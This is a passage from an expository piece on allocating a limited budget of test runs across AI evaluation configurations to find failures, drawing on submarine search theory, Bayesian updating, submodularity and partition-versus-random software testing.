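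Even then, the best plan's value is easy to bound. It is at least the value of the greedy plan, stopped before the first run that the remaining money can't cover. It is at most that value plus the fraction of the next run's gain that the remaining money would pay for. In the ten-dollar example, the next run is a second one of the first configuration. It would add 0.0651, and the remaining four dollars would pay for two-thirds of it. The best plan's value must therefore lie between 0.07 and 0.113, and it is in fact 0.0975.

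The loss is always less than the gain from that next run. It is serious with a budget of ten dollars and two expensive configurations, but usually negligible with hundreds of runs. In the running example, a run at the end of the budget adds less than 0.001 of a failing configuration.

Fox's *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis* similarly shows that adding units one at a time under a single constraint produces undominated plans, meaning that no other plan does better for the same cost or less. But this method can miss the best plan for some budgets. *An Allocation Problem with Applications to Operations Research and Statistics* (1963) proves that, when units must be whole, meeting the Lagrange condition is sufficient but not necessary for a plan to be optimal. For example, the two runs of the second configuration are the best use of ten dollars, even though the first configuration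 still offers more per dollar than either of them.

### Where the formula came from

Mathematicians worked out the formula during the Second World War to help the United States Navy find submarines. According to Richardson, search theory began with Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, who had developed many of its basic ideas by the spring of 1942. Koopman described the work in a confidential 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. Koopman (1957) later published the results on dividing effort in an open journal, with new methods of proof.

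Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, describes Koopman's simplest case. A stationary submarine is in one of two regions, with probabilities w₁ and w₂. An aircraft can fly a total distance L and detects anything within a strip of width W along its path. Suppose it flies the whole distance at random over one region of area A, and its path is divided into N short pieces. Each piece covers a fraction WL/(NA) of the region, so the chance of missing a submarine in that region is (1 − WL/(NA))^N. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−WL/A).

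Each short piece of the path plays the part of a run. The probability of finding the submarine is

w₁(1 − e^(−WL₁/A₁)) + w₂(1 − e^(−WL₂/A₂))

which is the evaluator's objective, with distance flown in place of runs and W/A in place of r. Koopman also found the cut-off. All the flying should take place in region 2 if

w₁/A₁ ≤ (w₂/A₂)e^(−WL/A₂)

The left side is the probability density in region 1, which is unsearched. The right side is the density left in region 2 after the aircraft has used its whole range there. D is like region 1 because, even after 1,000 runs on the other configurations, another run on them still offers more than the first run on D.

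Later work widened the range of problems that could be solved. In *The Theory of Search* (1958), Charnes and Cooper recast the division of effort as a convex programming problem. General methods exist for solving such optimisation problems, so a computer could handle many regions. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), de Guenin, of the oil company Esso Standard, dropped the assumption that the chance of a miss falls exponentially with effort. Engler mentions mining and oil exploration as cases where that assumption doesn't hold.

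In AI tests too, a configuration's failure rate may be uncertain. The chance that n runs all pass is then an average over the possible rates, and it no longer falls exponentially with n. The evaluator should still compare the next run's expected gain across configurations, but the logarithmic formula does not give the best division of runs in this case.

Lawrence Stone treated the subject generally in his 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*. In *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, Hong (2022) describes Stone's main method as gradually lowering the minimum "attractiveness" a place must have to receive more effort. The planner stops when the budget runs out, and the minimum at that point is λ. Such a plan gives the best chance of success at every moment of the search, so it remains a good plan if the search ends early.

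Richardson shows that when an object is most likely to be near a known point, and less likely to be farther out, the best plan is to search a disk around that point. The disk grows as more time becomes available, and the planes search the middle repeatedly. Similarly, in the running example, B, C and D join the plan one by one as the budget grows, and A still gets an occasional run.

The Navy used these methods in 1966 to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Palomares, Spain, and in 1968 to look for the lost submarine *Scorpion*.

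### What an unsuccessful search changes

When a search finds nothing, the probabilities of the possible locations change. Suppose exactly one configuration has a failure, as in the submarine problem. After nᵢ clean runs of each configuration, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the failure is in configuration i:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^nⱼ

The chance that the next run of configuration i finds the failure is wᵢ′pᵢ. The denominator of wᵢ′ is the same for every configuration, so ranking by wᵢ′pᵢ gives the same order as ranking by wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ. The greedy algorithm is therefore the same as updating the weights after every clean run and then running the configuration most likely to reveal the failure. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits this rule to Blackwell and independently to Black, in a form that divides each box's chance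 of success by its search time. They were minimising the expected time to find the object, and the same order is best for that too.

In an example from Lidbetter, an object is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a look in the right box finds it half the time. After one unsuccessful look in box 1, the probabilities are one-third for box 1 and two-thirds for box 2, so the searcher should look in box 2 next. If that look also fails, the boxes are equally likely again.

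With A, B, C and D the probabilities can drift much further. Suppose each is equally likely to contain the one failure, which would show up at the rate given for that configuration. The best split of 1,000 runs is again 88, 285, 627 and 0, and it has a 66% chance of finding the failure. If it finds nothing, the probabilities become:

| Configuration | Probability before | Probability after | Chance that the next run there finds it |
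|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.8% | 0.040% |
| B | 25% | 4.2% | 0.042% |
| C | 25% | 21.1% | 0.042% |
| D | 25% | 73.9% | 0.015% |

The failure is now probably in D, which nobody has tested yet. The next run should still go to B, which is very slightly more likely than C to reveal the failure. A run of B is almost three times as likely to find the failure as a run of D, because D's failure would rarely show up in a single run even if it were there.

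The same updating explains why, in the earlier example with B and the new configuration N, the best plan for finding any failure in 100 runs gave N 23 runs. N was equally likely to be harmless or to fail in 3% of runs, so its first run has a 1.5% chance of failing, compared with 1% for B. After 22 clean runs, the probability that N is the failing kind has dropped from 50% to 34%, and its next run has a 1.02% chance of failing. After 23, that chance is 0.995%, and B is the better choice.

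In the submarine problem, an evaluator gains nothing by stopping halfway to make a new plan. Engler notes that Koopman had already shown this for two regions: if a search fails and more effort becomes available, adding it in the best way gives each region the same total as planning for the full effort from the start. The search ends when it succeeds, so all the evaluator can learn before then is that it hasn't succeeded yet, and the original plan already allowed for that. The argument no longer holds when several configurations can fail, because finding A's failure after ten runs would free the other 78.

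The weights wᵢ are someone's beliefs about where the failure is, and Hong points out that such beliefs are always subjective. If they are badly wrong, the plan that is optimal under those weights will assign most of the runs to the wrong configurations.

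## What if one cause of failure shows up in several configurations?

The distinct-failure objective counts failing configurations, and the evaluator decides where one configuration ends and the next begins. Suppose A is a prompt, and someone rewrites it in ten slightly different wordings that all fail in 5% of runs for the same reason. If the evaluator lists the ten wordings separately in place of A, the best split of 1,000 runs changes a great deal:

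| Cause of failure | Runs, one wording of A | Chance of finding it | Runs, ten wordings of A | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 88 | 98.9% | 683 | over 99.9% |
| B's | 285 | 94.3% | 187 | 84.7% |
| C's | 627 | 71.5% | 130 | 22.9% |
| D's | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Expected causes found | | 2.65 | | 2.08 |

The second plan finds 10.8 failing configurations on average, but nearly all of them are the same problem in different words. It finds fewer distinct causes than an even split over the original four, which finds 2.36.

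Defining configurations too broadly causes the opposite error. If a configuration draws its prompt at random from a mixed set, it may fail for two unrelated reasons and still count once. Counting causes avoids both errors. It also better reflects the number of repairs needed, because one repair should fix all ten wordings of A.

### What counts as one cause

Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) treats two crashing inputs as the same bug if a single repair stops both crashes. The researchers took 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program, and ran each one on 812 versions to see which repair stopped which crash. They found that nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs.

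Without the repairs, testers have to guess which crashes come from the same bug. One common method, grouping crashes by which parts of the code each input executed, produced 57,044 groups for the nine bugs. Another, grouping them by the last few function calls before the crash, produced 595. About 16% of those 595 groups contained crashes from more than one bug, so a tester who kept one example per group could have thrown away the only example of a rare bug. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and another for two.

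The choice between counting crashes and counting bugs also affected a comparison of two fuzzing tools. One produced far more "unique" crashes than the other but found only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs was not statistically significant.

Recent benchmarks still face both errors. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find software bugs, identifies a crash by its type and up to three function names, so it can record one defect several times if a model reaches that defect by different routes. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes how distinct bugs can be merged into one if they crash a program at the same place.

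Causes are harder to separate in a language model, because developers usually can't patch one fault and leave everything else unchanged. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to describe each error, then clusters failures with similar questions and errors. For DeepSeek-V3.2, existing benchmarks gave 121 grouped failures in four clusters, while the ProbeLLM search gave 108 in ten. But the search deliberately looks for new topics, and the clustering compares questions as well as errors, so some of the extra clusters may be new topics rather than new causes.

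Huang and colleagues also propose a compromise between counting causes and counting failures. Each cause earns one point per failure up to a cap m, which rewards a few supporting examples but not hundreds. With a cap of one, the total score is the number of causes found.

### Dividing runs with a table of causes

Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that one run of configuration i reveals cause j, and let wⱼ be the value of finding that cause. Cause j stays hidden only if every run of every configuration misses it. If the runs are independent, the expected value of the causes found is

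Σⱼ wⱼ[1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^nᵢ]

If each configuration has one cause of its own, this expression reduces to the formula for separate configurations. Staib and Jegelka (2017) use the same expression in *Robust Budget Allocation via Continuous Submodular Functions* for the expected number of customers that an advertising campaign influences. Radio stations and other channels take the place of configurations, and customers replace causes.

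In this example, 300 runs are divided among three new configurations, X, Y and Z. One cause of failure appears in 1% of X's runs, a second appears in 1% of Y's runs, and each of the two appears in 0.7% of Z's runs. We assume for now that both causes never appear in the same run of Z, so Z fails 1.4% of the time.

| Runs of X / Y / Z | Expected failing configurations found | Expected causes found |
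|---|---|---|
| 102 / 102 / 96 | 2.02 | 1.63 |
| 150 / 150 / 0 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 0 / 0 / 300 | 0.99 | 1.76 |

The first row is the best split for finding failing configurations, and the last row is the best split for finding causes. Z reveals the first cause less often than X does and the second less often than Y does, but any run of Z can reveal either cause. When the runs are split between X and Y, each cause has on average only a 0.5% chance of being revealed per run. Z is the better choice as long as it reveals each cause in more than about 0.5% of runs.

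If Z always revealed both causes together, the expected number of causes found would still be 1.76, because an expected count is the sum of the separate chances. But the chance of finding both causes is 88% if they always appear together and 77% if they never do.

The table is difficult to fill in because the evaluator needs a rate for every pair of configuration and cause. Maji and Chowdhury suggest a hierarchical model, in which results from one scenario would also change the estimates for related scenarios.

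### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

With overlapping causes, the marginal value of another run of configuration i is

Σⱼ wⱼpᵢⱼ ∏ₖ (1 − pₖⱼ)^nₖ

where the product runs over all configurations k. Every run that could have revealed cause j makes it less likely that the cause is still hidden, whichever configuration the run belonged to. A run of X therefore lowers the value of the next run of Z as well as that of the next run of X. No run ever raises the value of another.

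Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Adding an item to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the larger one (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*). Here the items are runs.

The greedy algorithm finds the best split for separate configurations when runs cost the same. When configurations share causes, it can miss the best split, because a run of one configuration can lower the marginal values of others. Suppose only two runs are available. Configuration X always reveals the first cause, Y always reveals the second, and Z has a 55% chance of revealing each. The greedy algorithm starts with Z, which finds 1.1 causes on average. A second run of Z would add 0.495 and a run of X or Y only 0.45, so it chooses Z again and finds 1.595 causes on average. One run each of X and Y would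 have found both causes.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value when all choices count equally toward the limit.

Dutta and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the greedy algorithm has made some of its B choices and is still short of the best plan's value. Adding all B runs of the best plan would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those runs separately sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of it. The greedy algorithm's next run gains at least as much. After B steps, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

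The 63% guarantee is a worst case, and in the 300-run example the greedy algorithm finds the best plan by choosing Z every time. A refined guarantee uses the function's curvature, which measures how much of its value a run can lose once all the other available runs are in the plan. With a budget of ten runs of X, Y and Z, a run can lose little of its value, and the guarantee is 93%. With 300 runs, the guarantee falls to 63% because the other runs may already have found almost everything.

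The evaluator can also compare the greedy plan with the best split that allows fractions of a run. Staib and Jegelka point out that finding the best whole-number split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. The fractional version is a concave maximisation problem, which standard software can solve. No whole-number split can beat the fractional optimum, so the greedy plan falls short of the best whole-number split by at most the difference between its result and the fractional optimum.

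### When the rates are guesses

The guarantee applies to the value calculated from the rates the evaluator entered. Suppose the evaluator believes that Z reveals each cause in 0.7% of runs, but the true rate is 0.1%. The greedy algorithm still puts all 300 runs on Z and finds 0.52 causes on average. Splitting the runs between X and Y would have found 1.56, three times as many. If Z revealed neither cause, the greedy plan would find nothing.

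Staib and Jegelka propose choosing the split that performs best if the rates are the least favourable in a plausible range. If Z's rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.7% and the other rates are certain, this method gives 150 runs each to X and Y. The evaluator finds 1.56 causes on average whatever Z's true rate is. If the original guess was right, that is 0.2 fewer than the best split for that guess would find.

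In Staib and Jegelka's simulations, plans based on a best guess sometimes reached nobody under the worst influence rates, while the cautious plan did better. The advantage was largest when the budget was small. With a large budget, a plan that averaged over the uncertainty did nearly as well. These comparisons favour the cautious plan because they score each plan under the worst rates. The simulations also drew the true influence rates at random, even in the experiment that took its network of advertisers from Yahoo data.

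### How many random tests find every cause?

Some testers draw each test condition at random instead of deciding how to divide the runs. Working out how many draws they need resembles the coupon-collector problem, in which a collector buys boxes that each contain one of M coupons and wants the full set. If all the coupons are equally likely, the collector needs M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) boxes on average. *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) describes how Arcuri and colleagues applied the problem to software, with faults as the coupons.

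In the classic coupon-collecting problem, each box contains at most one coupon. Chi, Turrini and colleagues drop that restriction in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026). They test mathematical models of network protocols and other algorithms against several requirements, such as a limit on delay. Each test draws uncertain settings at random, and one draw may violate several requirements.

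Let aⱼ be the chance that one draw reveals a violation of requirement j. For two requirements, the average number of draws needed to find both is

1/a₁ + 1/a₂ − 1/q

where q is the chance that a draw reveals at least one of them. If every draw were a run of Z, finding both causes would take 143 runs on average if they always appeared together and 214 if they never did.

With many requirements, the exact formula needs a term for every possible combination of them. Chi and colleagues avoid this by looking at the expected weighted number of requirements whose violations are still undiscovered. They stop after the smallest number of draws k for which

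Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − aⱼ)^k ≤ ε

where ε is the amount the tester is willing to leave undiscovered. The rule doesn't require any information about overlaps. If every draw were a run of Z, each wⱼ were 1 and ε were 0.1, it would call for 427 runs.

Chi and colleagues compare this rule with a baseline they call "uniform allocation", which divides the permitted error ε evenly among the requirements and keeps testing until each requirement's error is within its share. Despite its name, the baseline does not give every configuration the same number of runs. Both rules draw tests from the same distribution and differ only in when they stop.

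Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of revealing one cause and a 0.2% chance of revealing another, with ε again 0.1. The baseline allows a 0.05 chance of missing each cause, and it takes 1,497 draws to bring the chance of missing the rarer one below that. By then the chance of having missed the more common cause is practically zero, so most of its allowance goes unused. The direct rule allows almost the whole 0.1 for the rarer cause and stops after 1,151 draws.

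The measured differences were smaller. Chi and colleagues tested ten families of models with 28 requirements in all and set ε at 0.1. The direct rule needed 9 to 13 tests, which was one fewer than the baseline in four families and the same number in the other six. In a calculation with invented violation rates, it saved nothing when all the rates were equal and 29% when the highest was eight times the lowest. The direct rule can never need more tests than the baseline, so these results show only how much it saves. They are not evidence for or against splitting runs evenly.

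The violations were also very common, with each requirement failing in roughly 34% to 45% of the sampled settings. To be safe, Chi and colleagues replaced each aⱼ with a lower confidence limit calculated from 256 separately drawn settings, about twenty times as many as the rule then required them to test.

For rare failures, estimating aⱼ is a much bigger obstacle. If a violation appeared in 0.02% of draws, as D's failures do, a sample of 256 draws would contain no example 95% of the time. The lower limit on aⱼ would then be zero, so (1 − aⱼ)^k would stay at 1 however many tests followed. With a weight of 1 and ε at 0.1, the rule would never allow testing to stop. A cause that nobody has listed has no term in the sum, so the rule can allow testing to stop before anyone has found that cause.

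## When is an even split the best choice?

Suppose the evaluator knows nothing that sets one configuration apart from another, and so holds the same beliefs about the failure rate of each. Let g(n) be the chance that n runs of a configuration show at least one failure, averaged over the failure rates the evaluator considers possible. One more run adds

g(n + 1) − g(n) = average of p(1 − p)^n

The gain from one more run shrinks as a configuration's number of runs, n, grows, and it is the same function of n for every configuration. If one configuration has at least two more runs than another, moving a run from the first to the second therefore raises the expected number of failing configurations found. The evaluator can repeat this until no two configurations differ by more than one run, which is the even split.

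Shifting runs toward an even split raises the chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rates are independent. The expected number of failures is the same for every split.

Suppose an evaluator knows the four rates in the running example but not which configuration has which rate. An even split of 1,000 runs finds 2.36 failing configurations on average, however the rates are arranged. Randomly assigning 88, 285, 627 and 0 runs to the four configurations finds only 1.75.

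### Starting from a prior

A common way to write down beliefs about a failure rate is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and it works roughly as if the evaluator had already seen a failures and b passes. After n clean runs, Bayes' theorem gives another Beta distribution with b + n in place of b, so the chance that the next run fails is

a / (a + b + n)

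If a and b are the same for every configuration, this chance is highest where n is lowest, so the next run should go to the least-tested configuration as long as all results are clean. With a = 1 and b = 99, for example, the chance starts at 1%, falls to 0.5% after 100 clean runs and reaches 0.29% after 250.

A second configuration with a = 10 and b = 990 also starts with an average of 1%, but the evaluator is much surer of that figure, and 100 clean runs lower it only to 0.91%. A newly written scenario and one with a long record can therefore deserve different numbers of runs even if the evaluator's best guess is the same for both.

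### Planning for the worst case

Now suppose that one configuration has a failure and the evaluator knows how often it would show up in each, but is unwilling to say how likely each configuration is to be the one. A cautious evaluator might then maximise the lowest of the detection probabilities. If one configuration has a higher detection probability than the rest, moving some of its runs to the others raises the lowest value. In the best plan all the detection probabilities are therefore equal, which means that rᵢnᵢ is the same everywhere, where rᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ) as before. The number of runs is then proportional to 1/rᵢ:

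nᵢ = B(1/rᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/rⱼ)

For A, B, C and D, this is nearly the same as dividing the runs in inverse proportion to the failure rates. About 890 of the 1,000 runs go to D, and the evaluator has about a 16% chance of finding the failure, whichever configuration it is in. With the even split, the chance is only 4.9% if the failure is in D, and with the best split for known rates it can be zero.

If all four configurations fail, the plan with this guarantee finds only 0.65 of them on average before rounding, little more than a quarter of what the even split finds. The Lagrange condition shows why, since it gives the same plan to someone whose probabilities wᵢ are proportional to 1/rᵢ, which means being 89% sure that the failure is in D. That belief is reasonable if an adversary who knows the test plan has hidden the failure, but few evaluators hold it about ordinary failures.

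If the failure would show up equally often in every configuration, the worst-case plan is the even split.

### Many prompts or many repeats?

An evaluator who can write or collect more prompts has to choose between running new ones and repeating old ones. Suppose 1% of prompts fail in 10% of runs and the rest never fail. The evaluator draws prompts at random and has 1,000 runs:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Chance of any failure | Expected failing prompts found | Expected failed runs |
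|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 48% | 0.65 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 1 |

With ten prompts, the evaluator will probably not have drawn any that can fail, and repeating them won't reveal a failure. When one of them can fail, it fails in about ten of its 100 runs, which is why the expected number of failed runs is the same in every row.

New prompts win however the failure rates vary. Let p̄ be the average failure rate over all the prompts the evaluator might draw, and suppose each prompt gets m runs. The function x^m is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of (1 − p)^m is at least (1 − p̄)^m. The budget covers B/m prompts, and

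chance of no failures = [average of (1 − p)^m]^(B/m) ≥ (1 − p̄)^B

The right side is the chance of no failures when B different prompts get one run each, so repeating prompts cannot lower that chance. The two sides are equal only if m is 1 or all prompts fail at the same rate. If every prompt failed in 0.1% of runs, all three plans in the table would have a 63% chance of finding a failure.

The number of failing prompts found follows the same pattern. The first run of a new prompt adds p̄ to this number on average, while another run of a prompt that has already had k runs adds only the average of p(1 − p)^k.

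The proof assumes that new prompts cost nothing extra and come from the same population as the old ones. Slight rewordings of one prompt don't qualify, because they tend to share its causes of failure. If writing and checking a new prompt in the example costs as much as ten runs, the best choice is to run each prompt 11 times, which finds about 3.6 times as many failing prompts for the same money as running each prompt once.

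Often the set of prompts is fixed, and the evaluator can only repeat them. When Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen thirty times as many runs on the same prompts, they found only about twice as many failing prompts. With enough new prompts of the same kind, they could have used the larger budget of 854,100 runs to test 170,820 prompts five times each and find roughly 23,000 that fail. But most of those would fail fairly often, so this would not help someone who needs to know whether a particular prompt is safe.

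Repeated runs also help show how precise an average is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. If all five runs of each task would give the same result, one run per task gives the exact average success rate. But the evaluator can't know from one run that the other four would agree, so a valid confidence interval has to stay wide.

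One plan gives every task one run and uses the remaining 220 runs to repeat randomly chosen tasks. If few of the repeats give a different result, the interval can be narrower than with runs drawn at random. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it was narrower on average in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

### Partition testing and random testing

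Software testers have argued about even and uneven splits since the 1970s. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into classes and test each class. In random testing, they draw inputs from the whole set, so large classes tend to get more tests. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute to two books. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final testing of a program, and in 1979, Myers called it probably the poorest method of all.

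*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared random testing with partition testing by simulation and found that random testing might often be more cost-effective. The simulations divided the inputs into 25 or 50 classes, and partition testing ran one test in each. Each class had a 2% chance that nearly all its inputs would cause failures; otherwise, fewer than 5% of them would. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests.

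That surprised many testers, including Hamlet and Taylor. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), they varied the number of classes, the tests per class and the spread of failure rates, and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They also pointed out a weakness in the model, whose programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should.

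Hamlet and Taylor then tried classes that random inputs rarely reach. When each of 24 such classes had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, and the program's overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better. When that chance fell to 0.1%, random testing was better. They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps only if it leads to more tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, code with a history of failure, and code that makes someone on the team uneasy.

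An even split can be only slightly better than choosing a configuration at random for each run. In the running example, with 40 runs, testing each configuration ten times gives a 47.0% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 46.6% for choosing at random.

#### The proportional sampling theorem

Weyuker and Jeng proved in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991) that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. With unequal classes, an even split can do worse than random testing. Suppose one class contains 99% of the inputs and fails on 1% of them, while the other class never fails. A hundred random tests have a 63% chance of finding a failure. Fifty tests in each class have a 39% chance, because half of them go to the class that never fails.

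The remedy is to give each class a number of tests proportional to its size. This rule became known as proportional sampling after Chen and Yu (1994) extended Weyuker and Jeng's results in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*. Proportional sampling is never less likely than random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are.

The proof is short. Let sᵢ be the share of all inputs in class i and pᵢ its failure rate, so that the overall failure rate is p̄ = Σᵢ sᵢpᵢ. With n tests in total, class i gets sᵢn. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so

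∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(sᵢn) = [∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^sᵢ]^n ≤ [Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]^n = (1 − p̄)^n

The left side is the probability that proportional sampling finds no failures, and the right side is the corresponding probability for random testing. They are equal only if every class has the same failure rate.

The theorem requires that the classes do not overlap and that the tester draws inputs independently, with equal probability within each class and with repeats allowed. Proportional allocation must also give each class a whole number of inputs. Chen and colleagues report a later proof that proportional sampling is the only rule with this guarantee for every program. Any other rule samples some class at a lower rate than the rest, so the guarantee fails for some program whose failures lie in that class.

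If the tester knows something about the failure rates, other splits are safe too. For example, according to Chan and colleagues, partition testing is at least as good as random testing whenever no class has a higher share of its inputs tested than a class that fails more often.

When dividing tests in proportion to class size doesn't give whole numbers, Chen and colleagues recommend giving each class one test, then repeatedly adding a test to the class with the smallest share of its inputs tested. If the program has few failing inputs, this method maximises the expected number of failures found in the worst case. When the classes are the same size, it produces an even split.

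*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs when nobody knows the correct answers. For example, a program that computes sines should give opposite answers for x and −x. Experiments on eight programs with 184 planted faults agreed with the theory.

#### How much is the guarantee worth?

The theorem compares proportional sampling only with random testing, which is often a weak standard. Chen and colleagues summarise experiments that ran one test in each of many equal classes. The average improvement over random testing was about 7.5%, and results for individual programs ranged from no statistically significant improvement to 27%.

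In 1998 Ntafos objected that proportional sampling makes a stronger method behave like a weaker one, and found little difference between the two in simulations. Chen and colleagues replied that both methods had nearly always found a failure in those simulations, so the results could not have differed much. They also denied ever calling proportional sampling the best way to divide tests. They recommend it to cautious testers who know nothing about where the failures are.

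Dividing inputs into classes also takes time. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul considered an ideal method that never tests the same kind of behaviour twice. Suppose a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester wants to check the behaviour of 90% of a program's inputs. The ideal method is faster than random testing only if each of its tests takes less than about 41 milliseconds. An evaluator who already has a list of configurations doesn't need to spend this time.

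The strongest case for dividing tests by class comes from *Partition testing vs. random testing*, in which Gutjahr (1999) treated the failure rates as uncertain. He showed that earlier comparisons systematically favoured random testing by assuming the rates were known. If the rates are independent and have the same average, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of classes.

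Suppose inputs fall into ten classes, one of which contains almost all of them. Each class independently has a 1% chance that all its inputs fail, and otherwise none do. Ten random tests will nearly all fall in the large class, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. An even split, with one test per class, has a 9.6% chance. If exactly 1% of the inputs in each class failed instead, both methods would have a 9.6% chance.

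Proportional sampling would do no better here than random testing, because it would also put nearly all the tests in the large class. Its guarantee holds, but an even split finds far more failures. The choice depends on whether the size of a class helps predict its failure rate. If it doesn't, the argument from identical beliefs applies and an even split is best for finding failures. Deployment weights matter more when the evaluator wants to make a safety claim.

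*FailureScope* (2026) compared an even split with a proportional rule on language model tasks grouped into 25 clusters. The proportional rule first tries to give each cluster a minimum number of tasks, then divides the rest by cluster size. *FailureScope* calls this rule essential with 25 tasks or fewer, because an even split gives each cluster only about one task and a reliable estimate of the failure rate needs at least three. But 25 tasks are only enough to give three each to eight clusters, so the other 17 would still have too few. With 100 tasks or more, the even split was slightly better because it didn't undersample the small clusters.

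### How wrong can the rates be?

Most evaluators have rough guesses of the failure rates, perhaps from an earlier version of the model, and need to decide whether to trust them. The table shows how many failing configurations an evaluator finds when they calculate the best split of 1,000 runs from mistaken rates. In the last column, the evaluator splits 200 runs evenly and divides the other 800 according to the guess. An even split of all 1,000 runs finds 2.36 failing configurations.

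| What the evaluator believes | Runs of A / B / C / D | Found | Found with 200 runs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rates | 88 / 285 / 627 / 0 | 2.65 | 2.60 |
| All rates are half their true value | 145 / 410 / 445 / 0 | 2.57 | 2.48 |
| All rates are twice their true value | 54 / 197 / 591 / 158 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| C and D could be either way round | 86 / 277 / 318 / 319 | 2.46 | 2.44 |
| C's and D's rates are swapped | 88 / 285 / 0 / 627 | 2.05 | 2.14 |
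| All rates are a tenth of their true value | 434 / 566 / 0 / 0 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| All rates are ten times their true value | 11 / 52 / 189 / 748 | 1.29 | 2.05 |

Misestimating every rate by a factor of two does little harm, and the calculated split still beats the even one. Swapping the estimates for C and D does much more harm, even though the estimates for A and B are right. C then gets no runs, and D gets 627 runs that have only a 12% chance of finding its failure.

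If an evaluator isn't sure whether C or D fails more often, splitting runs evenly between just those two is better than splitting all the runs evenly, because it still uses what is known about A and B. This finds 2.46 failing configurations whether C or D fails more often. It beats the confident plan on average if the chance that C and D are swapped is more than about 31%.

Setting aside a fifth of the budget gives only weak protection against swapping C and D. The evaluator finds about 0.04 fewer failing configurations when the guess is right and about 0.09 more when C and D are swapped. In the swapped case, the evaluator still finds fewer than with an even split. An evaluator who counts the reserved runs towards each configuration's planned total finds 2.63 failing configurations when the guess is right and 2.13 when it is wrong.

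The reserve helps far more when the estimated failure rates are ten times too high. The evaluator then expects A and B to fail almost immediately and gives them only 63 runs in total. Adding a reserve of 50 runs to each configuration, and reducing the rest of the plan to match, raises the chance of seeing A's failure from 43% to 95% and B's from 41% to 63%.

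## What is gained by changing the split as results come in?

If each run can only pass or fail, an evaluator with the any-failure objective gains nothing by moving runs between configurations as results come in.

As in the submarine search, all the evaluator can learn before the first failure is that every run so far has passed. An adaptive policy chooses each configuration based on the results so far, so the evaluator can work out its choices up to the first failure in advance and write them down as a list. Following the list produces the same runs up to that point as following the policy, and later runs don't matter to this objective, so no adaptive policy can do better than the best fixed list.

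The argument holds for any prior, even if configurations share causes of failure. Using a rule that chooses at random amounts to picking a list at random, so it can't beat the best list either. In the earlier example with B and the new configuration N, an adaptive evaluator who starts with N and switches to B when N looks less promising ends up with the same split as the fixed plan, 23 and 77 runs.

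Computer scientists call the ratio between the performance of the best adaptive plan and that of the best fixed plan the adaptivity gap, which *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) defines formally. *Probing to Minimize* (2021) proves that the gap is exactly 1, meaning the best adaptive plan does no better than the best fixed one, in a similar problem where a searcher inspects uncertain quantities to find a small one and each inspection uses part of a limited budget.

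Stopping early offers a separate benefit from changing the split. If all 1,000 runs are meant for A, the first failure comes after 20 runs on average, and an evaluator who needs only one failure can save the remaining runs. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) separates the benefit of choosing when to stop from the benefit of choosing what to test next. Under the any-failure objective, only choosing when to stop has a benefit.

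The proof does not hold if a clean run gives more information than "pass", as a graded score does. It also does not hold if the evaluator needs a second failure before acting, because the evaluator can then use the first failure to decide where to look for another.

### Dropping a configuration after its first failure

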